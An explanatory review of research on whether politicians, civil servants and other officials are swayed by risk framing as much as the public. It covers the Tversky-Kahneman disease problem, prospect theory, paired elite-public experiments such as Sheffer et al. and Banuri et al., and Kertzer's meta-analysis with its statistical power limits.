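# Do Legislators and Officials Respond to Risk Framing Differently from the General Public?

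## What is risk framing, and how are officials compared with the public?

Risk framing is the way a speaker or writer describes an uncertain danger. For example, they might report how many people will live or how many will die, or present the danger as a threat to health or to the economy. These choices can change what people want done about the danger, sometimes even when the facts stay the same. Psychologists and political scientists call that change a framing effect.

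*The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, by Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, points out that nearly all the experiments on risk framing used university students. Yet a small number of officials (elected politicians and appointed and career public servants) make most of the pivotal political decisions. *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, by Vis and Stolwijk, gives COVID-19 as an example of why these decisions matter. How governments assessed the risk affected how strict their measures were and how fast they took them.

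People who warn governments about uncertain dangers, such as epidemiologists, flood engineers and companies building advanced AI, have a practical reason to ask whether officials react to wording as citizens do. An adviser who assumes that wording doesn't sway officials the way it sways citizens may write "a 90% chance of no accident" instead of "a 10% chance of an accident" and influence the decision without noticing.

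### Equivalence and emphasis framing

Scholars have used the word "frame" loosely. To clarify the term, the political scientist James Druckman, in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), separates frames in communication from frames in thought. The first are the words, images and style a speaker uses, and the second are what a person takes to be relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's. Druckman divides these effects into two types.

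Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent ways. For example, an economic programme can be said to produce 95% employment or 5% unemployment, and a food can be described as 97% fat-free or 3% fat. A person whose preference changes between two such descriptions has reacted to the wording alone. Survey researchers found this effect in the mid-1970s, when 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech but only about 22% would "forbid" it.

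Emphasis framing stresses one aspect of an issue over another. People judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether they hear about it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. They tend to favour more spending on the poor when a speaker presents it as helping poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when the speaker stresses higher taxes. Each description raises a consideration that the other leaves out, so the two are not equivalent, and a sensible person might well change their mind on hearing the added consideration.

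That difference affects how harshly one should judge an official who responds to framing. A minister who prefers one vaccine plan when a briefing gives the number of survivors and another when it gives the number of deaths has violated invariance, the decision-theory requirement that preferences not depend on how the options are described. But one who backs a safety rule only after hearing the economic case for it may have done nothing wrong. Some cases fall between these two. In one survey, 36% of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% would if they had first answered a question about American reporters in Communist countries. Druckman considers this closer to emphasis framing because the earlier question makes people think about even-handedness.

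### The disease problem

The standard test of equivalence framing comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. One group read the results described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

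| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people survive | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Both rows describe the same two options. If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so the certain option is the same in both rows. The gamble is also the same in both, and it saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, as many as the certain option. A person could reasonably pick either programme, but the choice should not depend on the wording. Yet the share willing to gamble rose by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

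Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The inconsistency is between two groups that otherwise differed only by chance. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians, an early hint that training and professional experience might not remove it.

Tversky and Kahneman had some evidence that framing effects are not just carelessness about imaginary diseases. In a pair of money choices, most people took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices are worse than the two less popular options, because the chances of winning and losing are the same but the win is $10 smaller and the loss $10 bigger. Yet 73% of respondents picked the worse pair and 3% the better one. Another group chose similarly in a modified version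 played for real money. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all of them picked the better one.

### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Under expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total, so wording does not affect the choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which wording can change. Describing outcomes as "lives saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor counts as a gain, while describing them as "deaths" sets it at zero deaths, so each death counts as a loss. For a gamble with outcomes *x* and *y* at probabilities *p* and *q*, the overall value is *w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)*, where *v* is how much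 an outcome feels worth and *w* is the weight given to its probability. The function *v* flattens as gains or losses grow, so going from 0 to 200 lives saved feels like a larger gain than going from 400 to 600.

Suppose, for illustration, that felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives and that people take probabilities at face value (so Tversky and Kahneman's slightly different formula for all-gain or all-loss gambles makes no difference here). Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain option is more attractive. In the other wording, 400 certain deaths come to −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths comes to about −16.3, so the gamble feels less bad. In practice, people also tend to give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they deserve.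 This strengthens both preferences, because it makes the chance of saving everyone less attractive and the chance of losing everyone less frightening. Prospect theory also holds that losses feel larger than equal gains, but this has little effect on the choice here because it would magnify both options in the "deaths" version.

When a danger arises only under certain conditions, describing it in stages can also change people's choices. In another epidemic question, most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. But when the probabilities were smaller, they preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then described that second choice in two steps. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, the options were a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80% chance of losing 100. The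 overall odds were still 10% and 8%, but people chose as though the virus were certain to carry the disease.

Tversky and Kahneman called their theory approximate and incomplete, and noted that it fits some individuals badly. It describes a common pattern but does not establish how common that pattern is among officeholders.

### How much framing moves the public

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 138 experiments on political framing, is a better guide to what framing usually does in politics than a 50-point swing. It found medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions. By a common convention in psychology, a medium effect is a shift of around half a standard deviation, enough to put roughly 69% of one group above the average of the other.

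Framing had negligible effects on behaviour. Its effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames instead of just one. Amsalem and Zoizner concluded that politicians and other elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits, and that citizens look more competent than some scholars had supposed. Druckman had reached a similar view two decades earlier.

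The result on competing frames seems the most important for a comparison with officials. Officials who deal with a contested risk will often hear from industry, campaigners and their own scientists in the same week. An experiment that shows them a single message may therefore overstate its effect in a ministry, as such experiments do for citizens. Because framing has such small effects on citizens' behaviour, a shift in an official's survey answers is weak evidence of how that official would vote or regulate.

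People's prior opinions probably also matter. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of more than 160 published survey experiments, describes a long disagreement among scholars about how firm those opinions are. Some thought most citizens had no firm views on policy and would therefore follow whatever frame they were given, while others thought ideology and self-interest had largely fixed citizens' preferences. If the first group is right, officials should be harder to sway than the public on subjects they know, but they might be only slightly harder to sway on a new danger about which they have not yet formed an opinion.

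### How a paired experiment works

Politicians and citizens differ in so many ways that comparing their opinions reveals little about how they respond to wording. Researchers instead use a paired experiment, running the same randomised experiment on a sample of officials and on a sample of the public or of students. Within each sample, each participant reads one of two versions, assigned at random. The difference between the average answers to the two versions is that sample's treatment effect. The elite-public gap is the officials' treatment effect minus the public's.

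Here is an invented example with the disease problem.

| Group | Choose the gamble, "lives saved" | Choose the gamble, "deaths" | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Officials | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The gap is 30 − 40 = −10 points, so the wording changed these officials' choices somewhat less than the public's. The officials also gambled more often under both wordings. This is a difference in appetite for risk, which could exist even if framing affected both groups equally.

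Sample size is a serious difficulty because officials are few and busy. If 100 officials and 1,000 citizens had read each version, the 95% confidence interval around that gap would run from about −24 to +4 points. Officials could be much less sensitive to framing than the public, or slightly more sensitive, so a result of "no significant difference" from a study of this size would not show that the two groups are alike. Such a result is also uninformative if the wording moved neither group. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) raise this concern about many paired experiments. They also note that unless the researchers conduct the study in person, a staff member may have filled in the politician's questionnaire.

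The choice of comparison group also matters, because a gap may come from who politicians are (their age, sex or education) rather than from their experience in office. Vis and Stolwijk compared local politicians from 27 larger Dutch municipalities with students from three Dutch universities. Both groups were highly educated, so schooling was unlikely to explain any gap, but the students were much younger. To separate the effects of experience from those of personal traits, they also tried comparing long-serving politicians with newer ones, and party spokespersons on a subject with colleagues who did not cover it.

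Researchers have also used this method to study topics other than risk. Curtis Bram recently ran five experiments on whether local politicians, state legislators and members of the public would entrench their own party's power, and found that all three groups were similarly willing to do so.

### Reasons to expect a gap, and reasons to doubt it

The most familiar argument is that experience changes how people decide. Hafner-Burton and colleagues hold that highly experienced elites are more likely than students to decide as rational-choice models assume, and are better at strategy. Someone who has made hundreds of decisions under uncertainty may have learned to turn "400 will die" into "200 will live" without help. But the evidence that experience brings people closer to expected utility theory is mixed. Vis and Stolwijk count only six of the eighteen behavioural traits in Hafner-Burton and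 colleagues' own research survey as showing a difference between experienced and inexperienced decision-makers.

Politicians could respond to framing differently from the public because of how they are selected, even if experience in office has no effect. People choose whether to run, parties choose among them, and then voters do. If this process favours consistent reasoners, framing should affect politicians less than the public, but it may favour other traits. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the common assumption that politicians are more strategic than voters with other research in which office-seekers' personalities and work environment amplify certain errors of choice. On that second view, officials would be more sensitive to framing than the public.

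Accountability could also either weaken or strengthen a politician's response to framing. A politician who will have to defend a decision has a reason to check the figures carefully. But Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, starts from the theoretical point that elections can give politicians reputational reasons to pander, that is, to do what voters favour even when the politicians know better. If voters recoil from a plan that accepts 400 certain deaths, a politician may avoid it despite understanding that it saves 200 people. This would look like the politician's own framing effect, but it would actually reflect a prediction of how voters will respond to the frame. Career civil servants do not stand for election, so this pressure should affect them less directly.

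Advisers might reduce the effect of framing by presenting a risk both ways before it reaches the minister, though they can also pick one wording and pass it on. A survey experiment normally tests officials answering alone, so it doesn't capture their advisers' influence.

Officials may respond to framing much as the public does, because politicians think like other people and have less time than most to do it. Vis and Stolwijk note that politicians receive far more information each day than citizens do and, like everyone else, rely on heuristics, or mental rules of thumb. Skill with numbers may not protect them, since *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* links greater numeracy to larger framing effects. Vis and Stolwijk judge, based partly on Joshua Kertzer's meta-analysis of paired experiments, that the evidence so far favours similarity.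 They allow for exceptions, such as a weaker tendency among Dutch members of parliament to misweigh probabilities.

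## Does describing a risk as lives saved or lives lost sway officials as much as citizens?

In 2014 Sheffer and colleagues gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The wording changed both groups' choices a great deal and by similar amounts. The estimates below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, come from the paper's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

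| Group | Choose the gamble, "lives saved" | Choose the gamble, "deaths" | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPs | 41% (32–52) | 80% (69–88) | 39 points |
| Citizens | 36% (33–39) | 71% (67–74) | 35 points |

Staff members probably did not answer for these politicians. Two of the researchers explain in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that they met the MPs for hour-long interviews and handed them tablets and laptops to answer on. The citizens answered online, however, so the two groups differed in setting as well as occupation. The researchers also varied how publicly accountable the decision was. Sheffer and Loewen (2019) later studied accountability among American local politicians in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*.

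### Are MPs more susceptible than citizens?

Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject to common choice anomalies" than other people. In an early version of the study, which Pacific Standard covered in *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014), they found that framing affected Canadian MPs more than Canadian citizens. In 2018, two of the researchers wrote in Good Authority that politicians were "equally susceptible" to framing.

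Sheffer and colleagues' results suggest that wording affects MPs and citizens about equally, rather than affecting MPs more. The study used logistic regression to measure how wording changed the odds of choosing the gamble, meaning the share of people who chose it divided by the share who didn't. The "deaths" wording multiplied these odds by about 5.6 among MPs and 4.3 among citizens. The regression coefficients, which are the natural logarithms of these multipliers, were 1.72 for MPs (standard error 0.377) and 1.46 for citizens (standard error 0.108).

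The gap between the two coefficients is therefore 0.26, and its standard error is √(0.377² + 0.108²), or about 0.39. Researchers usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance, and this one is two-thirds of its standard error. In percentage points, the gap is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −10 to nearly +20, so MPs could be somewhat less sensitive to the wording than citizens or a good deal more so.

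Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of MPs, so surveying more citizens would hardly reduce it. If the true gap were 10 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four.

The results by country are less certain still.

| Country | MPs | Share of MPs choosing the gamble | Share of citizens choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 82 | 41% → 83% (42 points) | 32% → 74% (42 points) |
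| Canada | 43 | 34% → 79% (45 points) | 37% → 72% (35 points) |
| Israel | 29 | 53% → 69% (16 points) | 39% → 66% (27 points) |

The difference between the wording's effect on MPs and its effect on citizens is not distinguishable from zero in any of the three countries. The Belgian result deserves the most weight because the researchers interviewed 85 of the 100 federal MPs from the Flemish parties, and 82 of them completed the task. In Belgium, the wording had the same effect on MPs as on citizens, to the nearest point.

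The Canadian sample covered 43 of 308 MPs, half of them from the New Democratic Party, which held a third of the seats. The estimate is also fragile, because the share choosing the gamble under the "lives saved" wording fell from 34% to 25% in a separate analysis that needed each MP's age and sex, probably because six MPs had not given those details. The claim about Canadian MPs in the early version of the study rested on this small sample. In Israel, only 29 MPs answered, too few to establish that the wording affected them.

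MPs were older than the citizens and more often men, so Sheffer and colleagues also compared them with citizens of similar age and the same sex. The matched citizens shifted by 31 points in Belgium, 35 in Canada and 25 in Israel, and the researchers judged that matching made little difference. They did not match on education, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of holding office from that of schooling.

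MPs did seem more willing to gamble overall. Sheffer and colleagues found that, averaged over the two wordings, 63% of MPs and 54% of citizens chose the gamble, although the confidence intervals overlap. Other research makes this difference plausible. *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population* (Heß, von Scheve and colleagues, 2013) reports that Bundestag members surveyed in late 2011 were far more risk-loving than average people, and also more risk-loving than the self-employed.

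### The other tasks Sheffer and colleagues gave to MPs

In 2015 the researchers gave further decision tasks to MPs and citizens in the same three countries. Their statement that politicians are "as or more subject" to anomalies relies heavily on one of these tasks, which was about the sunk-cost fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it.

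Sheffer and colleagues had 382 MPs and 4,415 citizens consider a $500 million loan programme for small businesses. After five years, the programme had fallen either $50 million or $200 million short of paying back the investment. The department running it wanted another $100 million, and projected that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Eighty-four percent of MPs voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of citizens, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

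It is weaker evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy, though. If past losses drove the votes, support for the extension should have been higher when the loss was larger. It was slightly lower, at 81% instead of 86% among MPs and 70% instead of 72% among citizens, and neither difference was statistically significant. The extension was also a good deal if the department's projection was right, because $100 million would return either $150 million or $300 million. MPs may trust such projections more than citizens do, or like loan programmes more. Ideology explains little of the gap, since even MPs who opposed government intervention in the economy voted for the extension 81% of the time.

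A task testing preference for the status quo is closer to a framing experiment. MPs and citizens chose between an economic plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and another with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers picked one of the plans at random and described it as the current policy. MPs chose that plan 67% of the time and citizens 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Among MPs, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was labelled current policy and 34% when it was labelled the alternative, a shift of 35 points. Among citizens, the shares were 68% and 40%, a shift of 28 points. The 7-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. As in the disease problem, changing the description but not the plans had a large effect on both groups.

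In the last task, people chose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, MPs agreed to wait once the larger sum reached $14.3 million, and citizens once it reached $14.6 million, so the two groups were about equally patient. But these averages exclude the 30% of MPs and half of citizens whose answers were inconsistent. That difference is some evidence that politicians reason more consistently, although the presence of an interviewer could also explain it.

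### Politicians compared with students

Other researchers have found politicians less sensitive to gains and losses than students. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, gave elected politicians a questionnaire on political and public issues and concluded that expertise does not eliminate framing effects. In the working-paper version, they add that the politicians broke the rules of rational choice less than students did. The politicians were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses.

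Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, similarly found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. The MPs made some decisions with real rewards and some hypothetical political ones.

Linde and Vis also found that when a decision affects both policy and votes, votes seemed to matter more as politicians' reference point. This makes it harder to predict how a politician will react to a briefing. A minister may read that a plan will save 200 lives and still see it as a loss because the party will lose votes over it.

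More recently, Vis and Stolwijk gave 211 Dutch local politicians and 260 students a choice between a sure amount and a lottery. Politicians were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the lottery when the outcomes were losses than when they were gains, and students were 33 points more likely. The 16-point gap is large, but the samples are small. If half of each group answered each version, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 points (a larger effect among politicians) to 34 points.

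This task also differs from the disease problem in that it tests for the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses. In the usual version of such a test, the outcomes themselves differ, since people either win or lose money, so a person can treat them differently without being inconsistent. Prospect theory uses the reflection effect to explain why framing works. A weaker reflection effect among politicians is therefore a reason to expect weaker framing effects, but the task doesn't measure those effects directly.

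The choice of comparison group probably explains part of why these results differ from those of Sheffer and colleagues, who found no such advantage for politicians. Fatas and colleagues, Linde and Vis, and Vis and Stolwijk all used students, while Sheffer and colleagues used representative samples of adults. Students may respond more strongly to wording than most adults do. In the disease problem, the wording shifted Tversky and Kahneman's students by 50 points, Sheffer and colleagues' citizens by 35 and the MPs by 39. If students are unusually sensitive, politicians could be less affected by wording than students are, but no less affected than the voters who elect them.

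The tasks may also matter, because politicians might resist gain and loss framing better in a lottery than in a public health decision, where they have stronger feelings about the outcome. No one has yet separated these explanations by giving the same tasks to politicians, students and a representative sample of adults in one country. But comparisons with representative samples are more relevant to how officials differ from the general public, and they show no sign that politicians are less affected by framing.

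### Civil servants and public managers

Career officials write most of the briefings that ministers read, so their reactions to wording matter before a minister's do. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then Britain's foreign aid ministry. They invited random samples of professional staff, and 2,053 responded at the World Bank and 825 at DfID.

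The researchers adapted the disease problem to resemble decisions these staff might face, and the study overlapped with the 2014 Ebola epidemic. A new disease was expected to infect 12,000 people, and the staff had to say which of two treatments the health authorities should use. One treatment would certainly save 4,000 people (or, in the other wording, let 8,000 die). The other treatment was a gamble with the same odds as in Tversky and Kahneman's problem.

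Of the 1,314 staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of the 1,277 who read about deaths. The 43-point effect is precise to within about 4 points. This is the best evidence that framing strongly affects career officials, even when they work on such questions for a living.

It is harder to say whether the framing affects staff as much as the public, because Banuri and colleagues did not run the experiment on citizens. They compared their staff with Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose choices had shifted by 50 points in an experiment more than thirty years earlier. The 7-point difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The staff's shift was also larger than the 35 points that Sheffer and colleagues found among citizens, but the two teams described the disease differently.

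One of those differences could have inflated the effect. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, the disease was expected to kill 600 people, so "200 people will be saved" implies that 400 will die. In Banuri and colleagues' problem, the disease was expected only to infect 12,000 people. The "deaths" version stated that 8,000 people would die under the safe treatment, but the "lives saved" version did not state what would happen to the people the treatment didn't save, some of whom might recover on their own.

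The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that it should have reduced the framing effect by making the gamble more attractive in the "lives saved" version. But it could also have enlarged the effect, because a reader could take "4,000 people will be saved" as a minimum and "no one will be saved" as a catastrophe, and sensibly prefer the safe treatment. Some of the 43 points may therefore reflect a real difference in what the two groups thought would happen. This is unlikely to explain all of such a large effect, especially since Sheffer and colleagues found a similar one among MPs.

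Banuri and colleagues also compared staff by training and seniority. Health specialists, economists and senior staff chose the gamble about as often as their colleagues did. These rates combine both versions of the question, so they don't show whether the wording affected some groups more than others. The researchers don't report whether it moved health specialists less than other staff, and only about 4% of the sample worked on health.

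Officials also read many percentages that describe how well a service is performing, with no gamble involved. In *Are managers susceptible to framing effects?*, Olsen and Van Ryzin (2015) tested whether the wording of these figures affects how 170 public service professionals in the United States rate federal agencies. The professionals read, for example, either the percentage of targets an agency had met or the percentage it had not met. In the published version, Fuenzalida Aguirre, Van Ryzin and Olsen (2020) report on 191 professionals, who judged agencies more harshly when they read about "targets not met" or "job dissatisfaction" than when they read the equivalent positive figures. "Customer dissatisfaction" had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant.

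The researchers describe the professionals as susceptible "just like ordinary citizens". They base this comparison on separate studies of the public, such as one in which Danes had a lower opinion of public hospitals after reading how many patients were dissatisfied than after reading how many were satisfied. The evidence therefore shows the same kind of effect in both groups, but not that it is the same size.

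Their experiment is still useful because officials often see safety figures in this form. A regulator might learn that a safety system blocks 97% of dangerous requests or that it lets 3% through. Prospect theory's account of sure things and gambles doesn't apply, since the regulator isn't choosing between them. A simpler explanation is that negative words bring failures to mind. If so, an official who recognizes that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent might still judge a system more harshly when told it "fails 3% of the time".

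### Is it an error if no answer is correct?

Governments often rely on discussion to catch mistakes, so Banuri and colleagues tested whether it would reduce the effect of framing. At an annual retreat for DfID economists, 81 people answered the disease question alone in the morning, then discussed it in pairs and answered again in the afternoon. When working alone, they were 17 percentage points more likely to choose the gamble if they read about deaths rather than lives saved. After discussion, the difference was slightly larger.

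This is weak evidence that discussion doesn't help. With about 40 people reading each version, the 17-point effect has a margin of error of around 20 points, and the margin for the 39 pairs is wider. Discussion also had little chance to help, because both members of a pair had read the same version and neither could tell the other that the safe treatment could be described another way. A better test would pair an economist who had read about lives saved with one who had read about deaths, since they could see that "4,000 people will be saved" and "8,000 people will die" described the same treatment.

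Discussion did help with other tasks. It made the economists more accurate at reading a table of data about the minimum wage. *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases*, a World Bank summary of the research, also reports a sunk cost bias in the main survey. Presented with a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything, staff put the likelihood of spending the rest of the money at 40% when 30% of it had gone, and at 49% when 70% had gone. Discussion eliminated this bias among the economists at the retreat.

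Banuri and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether a question has a right answer. Someone who reads the table correctly can show a colleague why their reading is correct. In the disease problem, an official can reasonably prefer either treatment, so two people who discuss it can't prove each other wrong.

There are two arguments that a framing effect is not a mistake. The first is that wording can carry information. An official who reads that a treatment "will save 4,000 people" may reasonably suspect that the author favours it, and give some weight to the author's judgement. The second is that both treatments have the same expected number of deaths, so an official who only wants to minimise that number loses nothing by letting the wording decide between them.

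But an official can make a defensible choice for a bad reason. Two regional health authorities might receive the same figures, one as lives saved and the other as deaths, and choose different treatments. Each could defend its own choice, but neither could justify to its residents why the other region chose differently. The British civil service code lists objectivity among its core values, and a recommendation that depends on how the briefing's drafter worded the figures doesn't meet that standard.

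The tie-breaking argument also fails when one option is better than the other. Suppose again that felt value grows with the square root of the number of lives, but that the gamble in the original 600-life problem has a one-in-two chance of saving everyone instead of one in three. The gamble now saves 300 people on average instead of 200. Under the "lives saved" wording, the official still prefers to save 200 for certain, because √200 (about 14.1) is more than half of √600 (about 12.2). That choice saves 100 fewer people on average than the gamble would.

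The "deaths" wording can cause the opposite mistake. If the gamble has only a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, it saves 150 people on average, 50 fewer than the safe option. The same official would still take it, because a three-in-four chance of 600 deaths feels less bad (−18.4) than 400 certain deaths (−20). Both Sheffer and colleagues and Banuri and colleagues gave officials only disease problems in which the two options save the same number of people on average, so how many lives real officials would give up this way is unknown.

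## How large is the gap between officials and citizens across all paired experiments?

Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis covers 162 experimental treatments, including the disease problem that Sheffer and colleagues gave to MPs. For 88% of the treatments, there was no statistically significant difference between the effect on officials and the effect on the comparison group. This is the broadest evidence that officials respond to experiments much as citizens do. Guntermann and Lenz reanalysed the data and got similar results, but they doubted how much could be concluded from them because most of the treatments had no clear effect on either group.

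### Kertzer's meta-analysis

Kertzer collected paired experiments from 26 studies, many of which tested several treatments. In each pair, one sample consisted of political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants or military officers. The other was either a sample of the public or a convenience sample, such as students, who may be more sensitive to wording than most adults. Some studies were about risk, and others covered subjects such as newspaper op-eds, lobbying and political violence.

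For each treatment, Kertzer tested whether the gap between officials and citizens was larger than chance would explain. Of the 162 gaps, 39 (24%) were significant at the 5% level. About 8 would have been significant by chance even if the two groups had responded identically to every treatment.

Kertzer therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false alarms among the results counted as significant. It ranks the gaps from the smallest p-value to the largest, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. At the 5% level, the threshold is 0.05/162, or about 0.0003, for the first gap, twice that for the second, three times that for the third, and so on. The last gap in the ranking that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the gaps ranked before it.

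Nineteen gaps (12%) remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On average, no more than about one of these should be a false alarm, but the correction also discards real gaps. Chance would account for only about 8 of the 39 gaps that were significant before the correction, so around 31 were probably real. There is therefore strong evidence of a gap for 12% of treatments, and the true share is probably higher.

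Kertzer also compared opinions on foreign policy, using 1,504 survey questions asked of both American foreign-policy leaders and the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographics such as age, education and sex, it ranged from 0.76 in 1998 to 0.90 in 1986. Much of the apparent disagreement between leaders and the public thus came from demographic differences rather than from leaders' experience in the job. Someone briefing a minister may still care about the unadjusted difference, since the minister will probably be older and better educated than most voters.

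Guntermann and Lenz found similar agreement outside foreign policy. In the control groups of the paired experiments, the answers of officials and citizens had a correlation of 0.87, so options popular with one group tended to be popular with the other. The correlation would be just as high if officials liked every option 10 points more than citizens did, and it doesn't measure how either group reacts to a change of wording.

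### The replication by Guntermann and Lenz

Guntermann and Lenz first checked whether all 162 treatments belonged in the analysis, and removed 23. Twelve came from a study of op-eds in which the researchers had measured opinions on issues the op-ed did not discuss and had expected no effect. Including such treatments makes officials and citizens look alike only because neither group had a reason to respond.

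They then combined effects from the same study when the treatments and outcomes were similar, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, which left 90 effects. The combined estimates were more precise, and having fewer tests made the correction less strict. The results are below.

| Treatments included | Number | Significant gaps before correction | Significant gaps after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
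| All of Kertzer's | 162 | 39 (24%) | 19 (12%) |
| After exclusions | 139 | 36 (26%) | 16 (12%) |
| After exclusions and combining | 90 | 32 (36%) | 21 (23%) |
| Significant effect on the public | 28 | 13 (46%) | 12 (43%) |
| Significant effect on elites | 30 | 19 (63%) | 19 (63%) |

The last two rows are drawn from a total that Guntermann and Lenz give as 139 or 162 in their text, but the notes to their figures imply that it is the 90 combined effects. Either way, most treatments had no significant effect on the public, and most had none on elites.

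Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's main result holds under their choices about which treatments to include, since most gaps are still not significant. But they argue that researchers need more experiments with treatments that demonstrably work before they can confidently say that officials and citizens respond alike.

Both analyses use the absolute size of each gap, so the counts do not show whether officials responded more or less than citizens. The average gap is also a poor summary. A few very precise studies with gaps near zero dominate the weighted average, especially an experiment on probabilities by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser. An unweighted average is too high because random error inflates absolute gaps, particularly in small studies.

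Guntermann and Lenz also separated treatments that tested well-established psychological biases from the rest. They expected smaller gaps for the biases because researchers already knew that these affect both elites and the public. Of the 66 other effects, 27 (41%) had a significant gap before correction. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 24 effects for well-known biases, of which 5 (21%) had a significant gap. Officials may therefore resemble citizens more closely on tasks like the disease problem than in their responses to political information generally, though 24 effects are too few to be sure.

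### Why two null effects say little about similarity

Suppose researchers gave officials and citizens the disease problem in a language neither group could read. The wording would affect neither group, so the gap between them would be about zero. A meta-analysis would count this as finding no difference between the groups, although the experiment would contain no information about how they respond to framing.

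Milder versions of this problem are common. Participants may skim the text, or the two versions may differ too little to matter. Guntermann and Lenz found significant gaps in only 7% of cases where neither group had a significant treatment effect, close to the 5% expected by chance, compared with 63% of cases where both groups had one.

Null effects among both officials and citizens can still be informative if researchers show that participants understood the message, for example by asking them afterwards what the briefing said. If both groups remembered a warning and neither changed its mind, that would be an interesting similarity. But researchers reported a check of this kind for only 13 treatments.

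### How large a gap can a study detect?

A small study can also miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect or gap of a given size if it exists. For example, an experiment might have 150 officials and 1,500 citizens, with half of each group reading each version of the disease problem and about half of the participants choosing the gamble. The standard error of each group's treatment effect would then be √(0.25/*n* + 0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of people in that group who read each version.

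- For officials, it is √(0.25/75 + 0.25/75), or about 8.2 percentage points.
- For citizens, it is √(0.25/750 + 0.25/750), or about 2.6 points.
- For the gap, it is √(8.2² + 2.6²), or about 8.6 points.

The measured gap has to be at least about 17 points (1.96 × 8.6) to be significant. If the true gap were 17 points, the study would detect it only half the time, because its estimate would fall below 17 as often as above it. The true gap has to be about 24 points (2.8 × 8.6) for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the usual target. The study would detect a true gap of 10 points only about one time in five.

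A 24-point gap is very large. It is about half a standard deviation, roughly the size of a medium framing effect on citizens. If a frame had a medium effect on citizens, this study could reliably detect a gap only if the effect on officials were close to zero or about twice as large.

Surveying ten times as many citizens would reduce the detectable gap only from 24 points to 23. The researchers would need about 1,650 officials, with the same 1,500 citizens, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

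Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had far fewer officials than this. By Guntermann and Lenz's count, 21 of the 90 combined effects came from elite samples of 50 or fewer. With 50 officials and 1,500 citizens, a measured gap would need to be about 28 points to be significant. Guntermann and Lenz also cite an estimate that the average power of political science studies is 11%.

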